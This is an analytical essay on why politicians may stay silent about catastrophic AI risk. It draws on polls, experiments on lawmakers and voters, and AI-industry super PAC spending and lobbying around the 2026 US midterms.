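Some lawmakers seem to have thought that speaking out about AI risk was dangerous for them. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that staffers and MPs had predicted nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". The first supporters were the hardest to win, and signing became easier once 40 to 50 had signed. Each signature may have made the next one safer, or word may have spread as supporters introduced colleagues to the campaign.

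By February 2026 ControlAI had given 140 introductory briefings and had more than 100 supporters. Some supporters signed without a meeting, so dividing the two numbers gives a misleading success rate of about 71%. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* therefore leaves politicians who signed without a meeting out of its conversion rate.

ControlAI's records could support a better test of whether fear of electoral cost deters MPs from signing. About 42% of the briefings were for MPs and 35% for members of the House of Lords, or roughly 59 and 49 people. Both groups heard much the same case, but only MPs face election. If peers signed far more often, fear of electoral cost would be a plausible reason, although peers are also freer from party discipline and may have more time. Similar rates would count against that explanation. García Martínez does not give separate rates for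 the two groups.

These are a campaigner's own figures, and they cover people who agreed to a meeting, who were probably more curious than their colleagues. Oxford Martin School's *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament*, which has no campaign to promote, supports the basic point. It reports that researchers at a 2026 Westminster event met some visitors who knew AI infrastructure in detail and others who were new to many of the concepts.

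## Surveys and experiments with voters and lawmakers

Staying silent about catastrophic AI risk is safer for a politician if few voters would reward her for speaking about it. American pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in 2026, and the results differed greatly depending on whether they asked people how worried they were or which issues mattered most.

### Worry and priority

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys that used random samples. Each found more people negative about AI than positive. In a Pew Research Center survey from June, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. That ratio of more than five to one was up from about two to one in 2021. Roser left out polls of volunteers who sign up to answer questions online, because these can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of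 Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% in Pew's random sample.

In September, Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 38% said very concerned and 35% somewhat. Roser concludes that 73% believe there is such a risk, which goes a little beyond the answers. Because the question itself mentioned the danger, someone who had never thought about it could say "somewhat" without holding a firm view.

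*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in late September, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In February, 63% had told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). The summer's incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation therefore seem to have changed few minds on this question, but the two polls are hard to compare because Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Among those who gave Pew an opinion, 75% chose "too quickly", so the share who think AI is moving too fast may even have fallen.

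Ortutay and Sanders (2026) also report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults in the September poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents rated each aim separately, so they could call all of them important without trading one off against another.

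Questions about priorities make voters choose between issues. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach, economy is front and center* (2026) lists the issues that at least 4% of registered voters named in July. Apart from economic subjects, these were government ethics (9%), immigration (7%), healthcare (5%), foreign policy (4%) and Trump (4%). AI is not on the list, so fewer than 4% probably named it, although Pew may have counted some fears about AI and jobs under the economy.

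Among 1,000 voters who match the two polls, about 730 would be at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and fewer than 40 would name AI as an issue that matters to them in the election. Even if all of those 40 had extinction in mind, about 690 of the 730 worried voters, or 95%, would have named something else. The July survey came just before OpenAI disclosed its models' breakout, so AI may have mattered to more voters by the autumn. But *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities in late October.

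The same gap appears in worries about jobs. In March, seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That month, 3% told Gallup (2026) that unemployment or jobs was the country's most important problem. Many people evidently expect this harm without considering it the country's top problem, perhaps because it has not happened to them yet. If so, catastrophic risk is at a greater disadvantage, because an AI catastrophe has not happened to anyone.

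AI can still decide some votes despite its low ranking, since someone who puts prices first may choose on AI if the candidates sound alike on prices. Opposition can also have political force when there is a specific decision to oppose. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a poll in which 72% of people opposed an AI data centre in their community, almost the same as the share concerned about human survival. Ortutay and Sanders note that data centres featured prominently in major races before the midterms. Residents can see the building site and find out who approved it, but nobody can identify a vote that made extinction more likely. Arnold's conditions for tracing an outcome to a politician would predict this difference. Candidates who hear a lot about AI at town halls may therefore mostly be hearing concerns about data centres' use of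 electricity and water.

Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. In the poll that Labow describes, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. In July, 51% of adults agreed with neither party's AI policies, according to Pew Research Center (2026). A politician could see an opening because no rival has claimed the issue, or could conclude that voters would not believe her whatever she said, which is the kind of mistrust that Gailmard and Patty describe.

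### Why one survey found concern falling

The Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and reported that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. This finding can be compatible with the American polls, though it seems to contradict them.

General worry about AI can grow while worry about loss of control shrinks, because people may worry about other effects of AI instead. Seismic's respondents ranked AI's effect on human relationships as their top concern and job losses second. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, said his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. Almost any poll would count him as worried about AI, but that would not show what he thinks about catastrophic risk.

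Poll results also depend on how pollsters count answers. Quinnipiac's figure is 73% if "somewhat concerned" counts and 38% if it doesn't, a difference of 35 points. Seismic found a fall of 31 points between its two surveys, so a change in the wording or the answer options could have produced the whole decline without anyone changing their mind. A different mix of countries could have had a similar effect. The decline is good evidence of a change in opinion only if Seismic put the same question to comparable samples both times.

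Seismic's figures also appear to predate the incidents of summer 2026, and some of the concern may have returned since. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a mid-September poll, describes growing concern in the United States, though YouGov's panel is self-selected. If the decline was real and continued in Europe, a minister there would have less to fear from ignoring the subject than an American senator would.

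### What state legislators told researchers

Polls of lawmakers are rarer, and few lawmakers answer them. In December 2021, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to all 7,355 American state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states took part (*How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026). About 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73% considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. Almost all (96%) supported the careful management of AI, but few politicians would oppose that.

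The respondents resembled other legislators in sex, length of service and chamber, although 65% were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators. They may still have been unusually interested in AI. If one legislator in ten were keen on AI, and 8% of those legislators replied but only 1% of the others did, about 125 people would have replied, 47% of them keen. A survey like this could easily overstate how many legislators want to act.

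Even so, most of the legislators who replied wanted AI regulation nearly a year before ChatGPT appeared, which is evidence against the idea that legislators once thought AI needed no rules. But the results concern privacy, bias and innovation rather than catastrophe, so they do not show what these legislators knew or thought about losing control of a model.

### What makes AI a partisan subject

Jacobson and colleagues combined the survey with case studies of state laws passed between 2019 and 2022, and identified four things that can make AI a partisan issue. One is how a sponsor describes the problem. In Idaho, supporters of a 2019 bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that the software could be racially biased, which opponents denied. The Republican sponsor then argued for transparency instead, saying that nobody could see how much weight the software gave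 each factor. The legislature removed a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias and passed the bill unanimously.

The choice of remedy can also divide the parties. In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that made employers notify job candidates and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. A small group of Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment that called for some employers to report the race of applicants and hires, although it contained no means of enforcement.

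Who testifies may also affect how lawmakers vote. In 2021, ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed a Colorado bill on insurers' use of AI or asked for major changes to it. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, no academic testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, six academics supported a bill that limited facial recognition, and some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for it. The two bills also differed in subject and in who would bear the costs, so the academics' support may not explain those Republican votes.

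The remaining trigger is the policy area legislators associate with AI. If they treat AI as part of an established fight, such as the one over racial justice, they tend to adopt their party's existing position. Supporters can avoid this by presenting AI as a different kind of issue, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping".

On this account, catastrophic AI risk should be fairly easy to keep bipartisan, because it is a new problem, academics are among its best-known witnesses, and neither party has a traditional position on it. A proposal for a new licensing agency would be harder to keep bipartisan, because it raises the old argument about the size of government. In the survey, Republican support for building government capacity and expertise in AI was about 31 points lower than Democratic support.

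The table compares the parties' answers to questions about worry and about remedies.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults more concerned than excited about AI, June 2026 (Roser) | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Adults who say AI is developing too fast, September 2026 (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Adults who call AI's risks very serious, September 2026 (YouGov) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
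| State legislators who call social and ethical risks a major concern, 2021–22 (Jacobson and colleagues) | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| State legislators who prefer formal government regulation, 2021–22 (Jacobson and colleagues) | 67% | 38% | 29 |

Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans answered the survey of legislators, so the 6-point gap could easily be chance, but the 29-point gap is too large for that. The wider gaps among voters in September may mean the subject became more partisan over the summer. They may also come from the wording, since a question about pace prompts people to think about whether the government should slow AI development.

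These findings make strategic avoidance harder to detect. A sponsor who wants a frontier safety law may never mention extinction because she thinks the word would lose her votes from the other party. Apart from the bill she drafted, her public record would look much like that of a colleague who avoided the subject out of fear. Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, so their cases cannot show how often legislators dropped an idea before a vote.

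They also suggest that some agreement between the parties was shallow. Democrats may accept a weak rule as a first step, while Republicans accept it to prevent a stronger one. One Democrat in Illinois argued that telling job candidates about the AI could give employers cover to use it without addressing discrimination. A duty to publish safety plans could work similarly for frontier developers, and it would give legislators some of the same protection from blame as a low-effort substitute.

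### What staff and campaigners report

Congressional aides decide much of what members read and whom they meet. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior aides which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Inflation was chosen by 93% and the economy by 74%. Only 6% chose AI and data centres, with almost no difference between Democratic and Republican staff.

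The aides seem to have read voters fairly accurately, since so few people name AI when pollsters ask about their priorities. State legislators, by contrast, misjudged their constituents on disaster prevention. An aide who expects AI to win no votes has a reason to leave it out of a speech even without fearing the issue, so Punchbowl's result fits inattention at least as well as strategic avoidance. But the aides were describing what voters rank first, and a member who feared an attack advertisement after an AI disaster might stay silent even if no voter currently ranked AI at all.

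In another survey of House and Senate aides, by CNCT Capitol Pulse, 57% preferred a "reasonable combination" of federal and state AI rules to a single federal one, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). At the time, the White House and some congressional leaders supported preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. If the result is right, many staff disagreed with the leaders who control the calendar, which would be consistent with blocked action. However, the institute gives no sample size, and the word "reasonable" may have attracted aides who had no firm view.

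Campaigners offer the most direct accounts of private conversations with policymakers, but they have an interest in the conclusions. García Martínez, who briefed British parliamentarians for ControlAI, mainly describes their unfamiliarity with the subject. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, makes a similar claim about policymakers elsewhere. The author estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. At least a third of those the author had met at international forums did not know that serious people thought there was a big problem.

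These are rough personal estimates, and the author advises readers to discount them because CeSIA's work is to hold such conversations. Policymakers may also find it easier to claim ignorance than to tell a campaigner that they disagree. The author concedes that some policymakers heard the argument and dismissed it, which would be sincere disagreement.

According to the essay, almost all the think tanks whose staff discussed extinction freely with the author were vague about it in public. About ten organisations drafted a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk, because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission, but it had removed the page on risks from its website, which the author now regrets. A politician could therefore meet an AI safety group without being warned of the danger, so records of such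 meetings are weak evidence that she knew of it.

### Experiments on attention and access

Experiments can show what changes lawmakers' behaviour without asking them for reasons. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email 7,355 state legislators about AI policy. They randomly assigned each legislator an email with a story, expert information or neither, and measured engagement, such as whether recipients followed links to further material. Stories drew about as much engagement as expert information, and both drew more than the plainer emails.

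If a single email can raise interest, some of the earlier silence was probably due to inattention. But the experiment took place before ChatGPT made AI familiar, and interest may be harder to raise now that legislators' offices already receive messages about it. Clicking a link is also private, so a legislator who avoided the subject in public might still read everything sent to her. A stronger test would compare what the legislators who clicked later said in public. If inattention explains the silence, their interest should show in speeches and questions, whereas if legislators are avoiding the subject strategically, those in close races should click as often as their colleagues but say less.

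*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political organisation tried to arrange meetings between 191 congressional offices and its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The organisation told a randomly chosen group of offices that the attendees were donors and did not tell the others. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices were told.

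The experiment shows that an office's ignorance of a risk may not be accidental. If senior staff give their time to donors, a scientist with no record of donating is less likely to reach them with a warning. The member may then be honestly unaware of the risk, partly because of whom her office chooses to see. But the experiment did not concern AI or measure votes or speeches, so it cannot show that money keeps anyone quiet.

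### Experiments on what the public hears

Some critics say that focusing on extinction risk from AI distracts people from the harms AI already causes. If so, a politician concerned about those harms might avoid the subject. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, tested the claim of distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about present harms, which still worried them more.

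This weakens the distraction argument about public opinion. Legislatures are different because committee time spent on one subject can't be spent on another.

People can also worry about a risk without acting on it. In March 2026 the British group Social Change Lab published a trial in which 3,467 adults in Britain read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job loss scored 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. The index appears to rank the harms against each other, so 14 does not mean that 14% would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which suggests that the low score had more to do with the subject of extinction than with a general unwillingness to act on AI. This gives politicians a reason to campaign on data centres or jobs instead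 of extinction.

A live event changed opinions more, though its audience was friendlier. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after an event at Harvard. Nate Soares, who argues that advanced AI threatens extinction, gave a talk, and Greg Kestin raised counterarguments in a discussion. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe loss of human power, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

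That pattern suggests that information matters most to people who have little of it, which supports inattention as an explanation. But the study had no control group, Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, and the audience had chosen to attend. About 180 people came, and 40 answered only the first survey. If people who disliked the argument left early, the average would have risen even if the talk barely changed the views of those who stayed. The starting estimates were also far from typical, since the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey answered 5% to a similar question.

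Ordinary political persuasion usually has smaller effects. The essay by CeSIA's head cites research by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. One briefing may be enough to inform a lawmaker who knew nothing about the subject, but it is unlikely to persuade a sceptical lawmaker to sponsor a bill.

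### Whether voters would reward an AI safety law

None of these experiments tested how people choose between candidates, which is what a legislator most needs to know. Gilens and colleagues' survey on disaster spending comes closest. In it, hypothetical governors gained support when they spent on prevention. Researchers could do the same for AI by showing each respondent one invented candidate, who either backs a frontier safety law or does not mention it, and comparing the levels of support.

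Experiments that measure how much support a candidate gains by backing a law would need a large sample. In the simple model of a legislator's choice, she is much more willing to back a law if it gains her 2.5 points of support instead of 0.5. If about half of respondents support the candidate, a study needs about 12,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-point gain at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 0.5-point gain takes about 314,000. Showing each person several pairs of candidates would reduce these numbers, but a typical poll of 1,000 or 2,000 people is far too small to tell whether the gain is large enough to influence a legislator.

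A realistic version of the experiment would show respondents the candidate's support for the law alongside an opposing advertisement claiming that the law would help China or destroy jobs. If support disappeared when people saw the advertisement, a legislator would have good reason to keep quiet, however many of her constituents said they were worried.

A separate experiment is needed to test how voters assign blame. Researchers could describe the same AI disaster to every participant and randomly vary the politician's record. She might have backed a law, ignored a public warning, never received a warning, or cancelled the hearing where she would have heard one. The answers would show whether voters forgive politicians who didn't know about the risk, which is an assumption of the model, and whether they still forgive those who deliberately avoided finding out.

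## Campaign money and lobbying in the United States

Candidates have more reason to fear opposing ads when someone is ready to pay for them. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Much of the money came from people who want stronger AI rules, so not all of it pushed lawmakers towards silence on AI risk.

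### How money could keep a subject quiet

A super PAC can discourage lawmakers from sponsoring a bill without running any advertisements against them. Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest network of super PACs, states that it opposes policies that hold back innovation "and those who support that agenda", according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). A lawmaker who knows this, and knows how much money the network has, can infer that it may spend against her if she sponsors such a bill.

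The first lawmaker to sponsor a frontier safety bill faces the greatest risk. In July 2026 the network had about $51 million left, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of a spending tracker run by the technology critic Molly White. It had spent about $8 million against one candidate, Alex Bores of New York, so it could afford six more campaigns of that size. Suppose 60 lawmakers are considering sponsoring such a bill, and each campaign reduces its target's vote share by 10 points, which is probably more than most advertising can do. A lawmaker who sponsors the bill alone should expect to lose 10 points. If all 60 sponsor it together, each has a one in ten chance of being targeted, for an expected loss of 1 point.

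In the earlier model, a legislator facing a cost of 10 points would never back the law, however likely a disaster was. At a cost of 1 point, she would back it once the chance of a visible disaster passed 6.25%. The 60 lawmakers would therefore be fairly safe as a group, but none wants to go first. If nobody does, the network spends nothing on attacks, and its filings look the same as if no lawmaker had wanted a bill.

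Kalla and Broockman's experiment with donors showed that money can also affect who a lawmaker hears from. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that wants less money in politics, told WYSU that election spending helps shape "who is at the table" when Congress writes legislation.

Lobbyists can influence the agenda by doing some of a lawmaker's work, even without threats or donations. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists mostly help members who already agree with them, by supplying information, political advice and labour. On this account, lobbying affects what a member has time for rather than what she believes. A member who cares about both data centres and frontier safety will probably do more about the one for which lobbyists supply finished amendments and a list of likely supporters. She would neglect the other through inattention,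 partly because someone had paid for lobbying on the first.

### Who paid

| Network | Stated aim | Main known donors | Spending on 2026 races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | A single national AI framework that overrides stricter state laws | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | $24.7 million by July |
| Public First | Stronger AI safeguards | Anthropic, through a nonprofit; Dario Amodei | $20.8 million by July |
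| Meta's committees | Influence over state AI policy | Meta | $1.9 million by June |
| You Can Push Back | AI regulation | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire | $3.3 million on the Bores race |

Leading the Future, a network made up of one super PAC for Democrats, one for Republicans and a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, started in August 2025. Andreessen and Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in OpenAI, gave it $25 million each, according to Stan. Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. Citation Needed describes the network as a copy of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, with which it shares a strategist.

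The network has announced raising more money than its filings show. In April it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By July its three super PACs had reported raising $75.8 million. Unpaid pledges or money held by the nonprofit could account for the difference. A group that hopes to deter opponents also has a reason to announce the largest figure it can defend.

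Public First started a few months later as a direct response. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million, and that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from using the company's money on elections. That restriction has limited effect, because a gift that pays for a group's other work frees its unrestricted money for campaigns. Citation Needed notes that critics suspect Anthropic wants rules that would help its own business, though a company can sincerely want a law that also benefits it.

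There is less evidence about Meta. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker that cites federal filings, listed four Meta committees in June. Two of them, for state races in Texas and Illinois, accounted for the $1.9 million. The other two had $45 million and $20 million and were dormant. A large unspent fund is consistent with a threat that worked without being carried out, but Meta may simply have been saving the money for later races.

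Wilson's and Olson's theories suggest that a few companies would combine against a safety law that burdens them all, but the developers split. By July the pro-regulation network had spent almost as much as its rival, and a lawmaker who sponsored a safety bill could attract wealthy supporters as well as wealthy opponents.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, a New York state assemblyman, was a leading sponsor of the RAISE Act, a state law that requires large AI developers to publish their safeguards and report safety incidents. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, a Manhattan seat so safely Democratic that the primary would in effect decide the election.

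An early advertisement from Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Bores told the West Side Rag that the first advertisements were really meant for Governor Kathy Hochul, who had not yet signed his bill but later did.

According to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026), Think Big spent $326,000 on the next advertisement, which told voters that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars building technology for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) at his former employer, the data company Palantir. Bores said he had never worked on the ICE contract and had left Palantir because of it, and his lawyers demanded that the advertisement be taken down. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was a donor to Leading the Future's Republican arm.

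Attacking the candidate over deportations made sense for a group that wanted to win, because Democrats in Manhattan were angry about deportations and few of them would have turned against a candidate for regulating AI. Other politicians could easily find out who had paid for the attack and why, so they could understand that it was about AI even if voters did not. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether voters punish support for AI safety, since many of them may not have known that AI was the reason for the attack.

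Pro-safety groups spent $19 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Other tallies of total spending range from $21.3 million for the two main networks alone to more than $29 million for all AI and technology groups. The support also became a liability for Bores. At a debate in June, his rival Micah Lasher said that Bores complained about one AI company's millions but kept quiet about money from Anthropic and a crypto billionaire, Fortune (2026) reported.

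Lasher won the primary on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Rogelberg notes that Lasher had been the favourite and that former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to support him. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

Lasher and Bores both supported the RAISE Act and ran for the same seat, but only Bores became a target. The industry evidently went after the person most closely identified with the law rather than everyone who had backed it. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, described Leading the Future's message as a warning to anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry's input. Such a threat would not stop many members from voting for a popular bill, but it could keep one from being introduced.

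It is unclear whether the attacks hurt Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened, and that the backlash had lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). But Calvin is an ally, and candidates often rise from single digits as voters learn their names. When the two sides had spent a combined $2.55 million, each had a poll indicating that its own advertisements were working, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. Bores called the spending against him "a credential" in an article for The Nation.

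Bores's defeat did not silence everyone else. Later that month Abdul El-Sayed, then a candidate in Michigan's Democratic primary for the Senate, published a plan for public ownership and governance of AI that went much further than Bores's law, The New Republic reported. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, won his race for the state Senate after attacking AI super PACs. The White House had pressed him earlier in the year to drop an AI transparency bill. These examples are weak evidence that the threat failed, because reporters can find the politicians who defied it but seldom learn when someone decides not to write a bill.

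### Safe seats, close races and win rates

After the November elections, a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of the 93 races in which it spent money, or about 92%. A committee can have a similar success rate even if its money has no effect on the results. If it backs 80 favourites who each have a 95% chance of winning and 20 candidates who each have a 50% chance, on average 76 of the favourites and 10 of the others will win, a success rate of 86%.

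In *Election results*, White explains that her tracker treats a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or leaning to one party. By her count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (56%). About half of its $154.5 million went to campaigns that lost, according to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

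AI groups also avoided close races in the autumn. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It could probably achieve a high win rate in those races, but that would reflect its choice of candidates more than its power.

As of 4 November, crypto and AI groups had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 decided competitive races where they had spent money, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of this was crypto money, since the Ohio Senate race alone accounted for more than $64 million of the losses. AI groups spent in nine of the 12 races.

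| Race | Spending by AI groups | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Lost |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican) | Lost |
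| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Lost in November |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary; $612,000 against her afterwards | Lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Won |
| Colorado, 8th district | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) in his primary; $600,000 against his Republican opponent | Rutinel won |

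AI groups supported eight Republicans in these races, and seven of them lost. Democrats won eight of the nine seats, so party alone predicts almost every result, and the losses don't establish a revolt against the industry. Marques lost too, and the money behind him came from Public First, which supports regulation. The table also combines pro-regulation groups with other AI groups. Rutinel's backers want stricter rules, and White doubts that the other groups count his victory as theirs.

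The industry's largest bet on a close general election was in South Carolina. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", and on election day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Industry support may have hurt Graham by tying her to them. But voters would then have been punishing her for favouring data centres, and a senator could learn little from that about the politics of catastrophic risk.

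The losses may have weakened these groups' threat to lawmakers. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said in 2024 that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Fairshake claimed credit when Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, lost his Senate seat that year, but he won a seat back in 2026 despite the industry's $64 million. White argues that much of these groups' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear, and that lawmakers now have less reason to be afraid. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Still, Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, and a member in a safe seat worries less about the general election than about a primary, where few people vote and one well-funded rival can matter a great deal.

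### Lobbying

Federal law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying. Anthropic spent $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $1.97 million in the second, while OpenAI spent $1.02 million and $1.2 million, according to WYSU and Quartz (2026). Anthropic's half-year total was nearly three times that of a year earlier, and OpenAI's was nearly double. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the same six months, close to their usual amounts, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times figures. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

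Anthropic and OpenAI, the two specialist AI developers, are still small lobbyists. Together they spent $5.75 million on lobbying in half a year, less than Leading the Future spent against Bores. The older technology companies lobby on a much larger scale. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter, about three for every five members of Congress.

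OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, and lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The two totals can't be added together, because the first covers everything the four companies lobbied about, including tax and antitrust, and the second includes fees from some of the same companies.

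Companies must list the subjects and bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took. Anthropic's reports could reflect work for a safety law and OpenAI's work against one, or both could mostly concern data centres and export controls. The timing of their spending is more informative. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes a spike in lobbying spending in the third quarter, after the summer's incidents had made regulation more likely. Companies seem to have spent more because the subject was already on the agenda, rather than to keep it off.

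Research on industry influence over AI policy relies more on interviews and theory than on voting records. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts about how companies might capture American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting and 13 mentioned advocacy. They mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. These findings are expert opinion, and agenda-setting can mean promoting a subject as well as keeping it off the agenda.

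In *Why and How Is the Power of Big Tech Increasing in the Policy Process?*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) use Kingdon's streams framework to argue that the companies behind generative AI can influence the problem, policy and politics streams at once. This would help explain why the industry supplies so many of the witnesses at congressional hearings, but so would its technical knowledge. The paper does not measure whether any lawmaker dropped a bill or changed a vote because of a company.

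### Whether the money changed anyone's conduct

Donors prefer to back people who already agree with them, so their money may have had no effect on a friendly vote from a lawmaker they supported. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that pro-AI groups spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Newsweek scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, as one would expect if the money followed existing views.

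Ritchie Torres of New York, whose overall score was 3.4, was the only Democrat to receive more than $1 million from these groups. Newsweek published the scores in September, after his June primary and after super PACs had done nearly all their spending for him. He may have attracted the money because he was already friendly to the industry, or he may have become friendlier after receiving it. A single score cannot show which happened, so researchers would need his record from before Leading the Future existed.

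Election results are an even less direct measure of influence. A committee could help elect a candidate who then votes against its position, or lose every race and still make the winners afraid to oppose it. In New York, the industry's main target lost to a man who had co-sponsored the same law and promised similar policies. Kovacevich expected Democrats to win control of Congress and work on a bipartisan AI law regardless of what the groups had spent.

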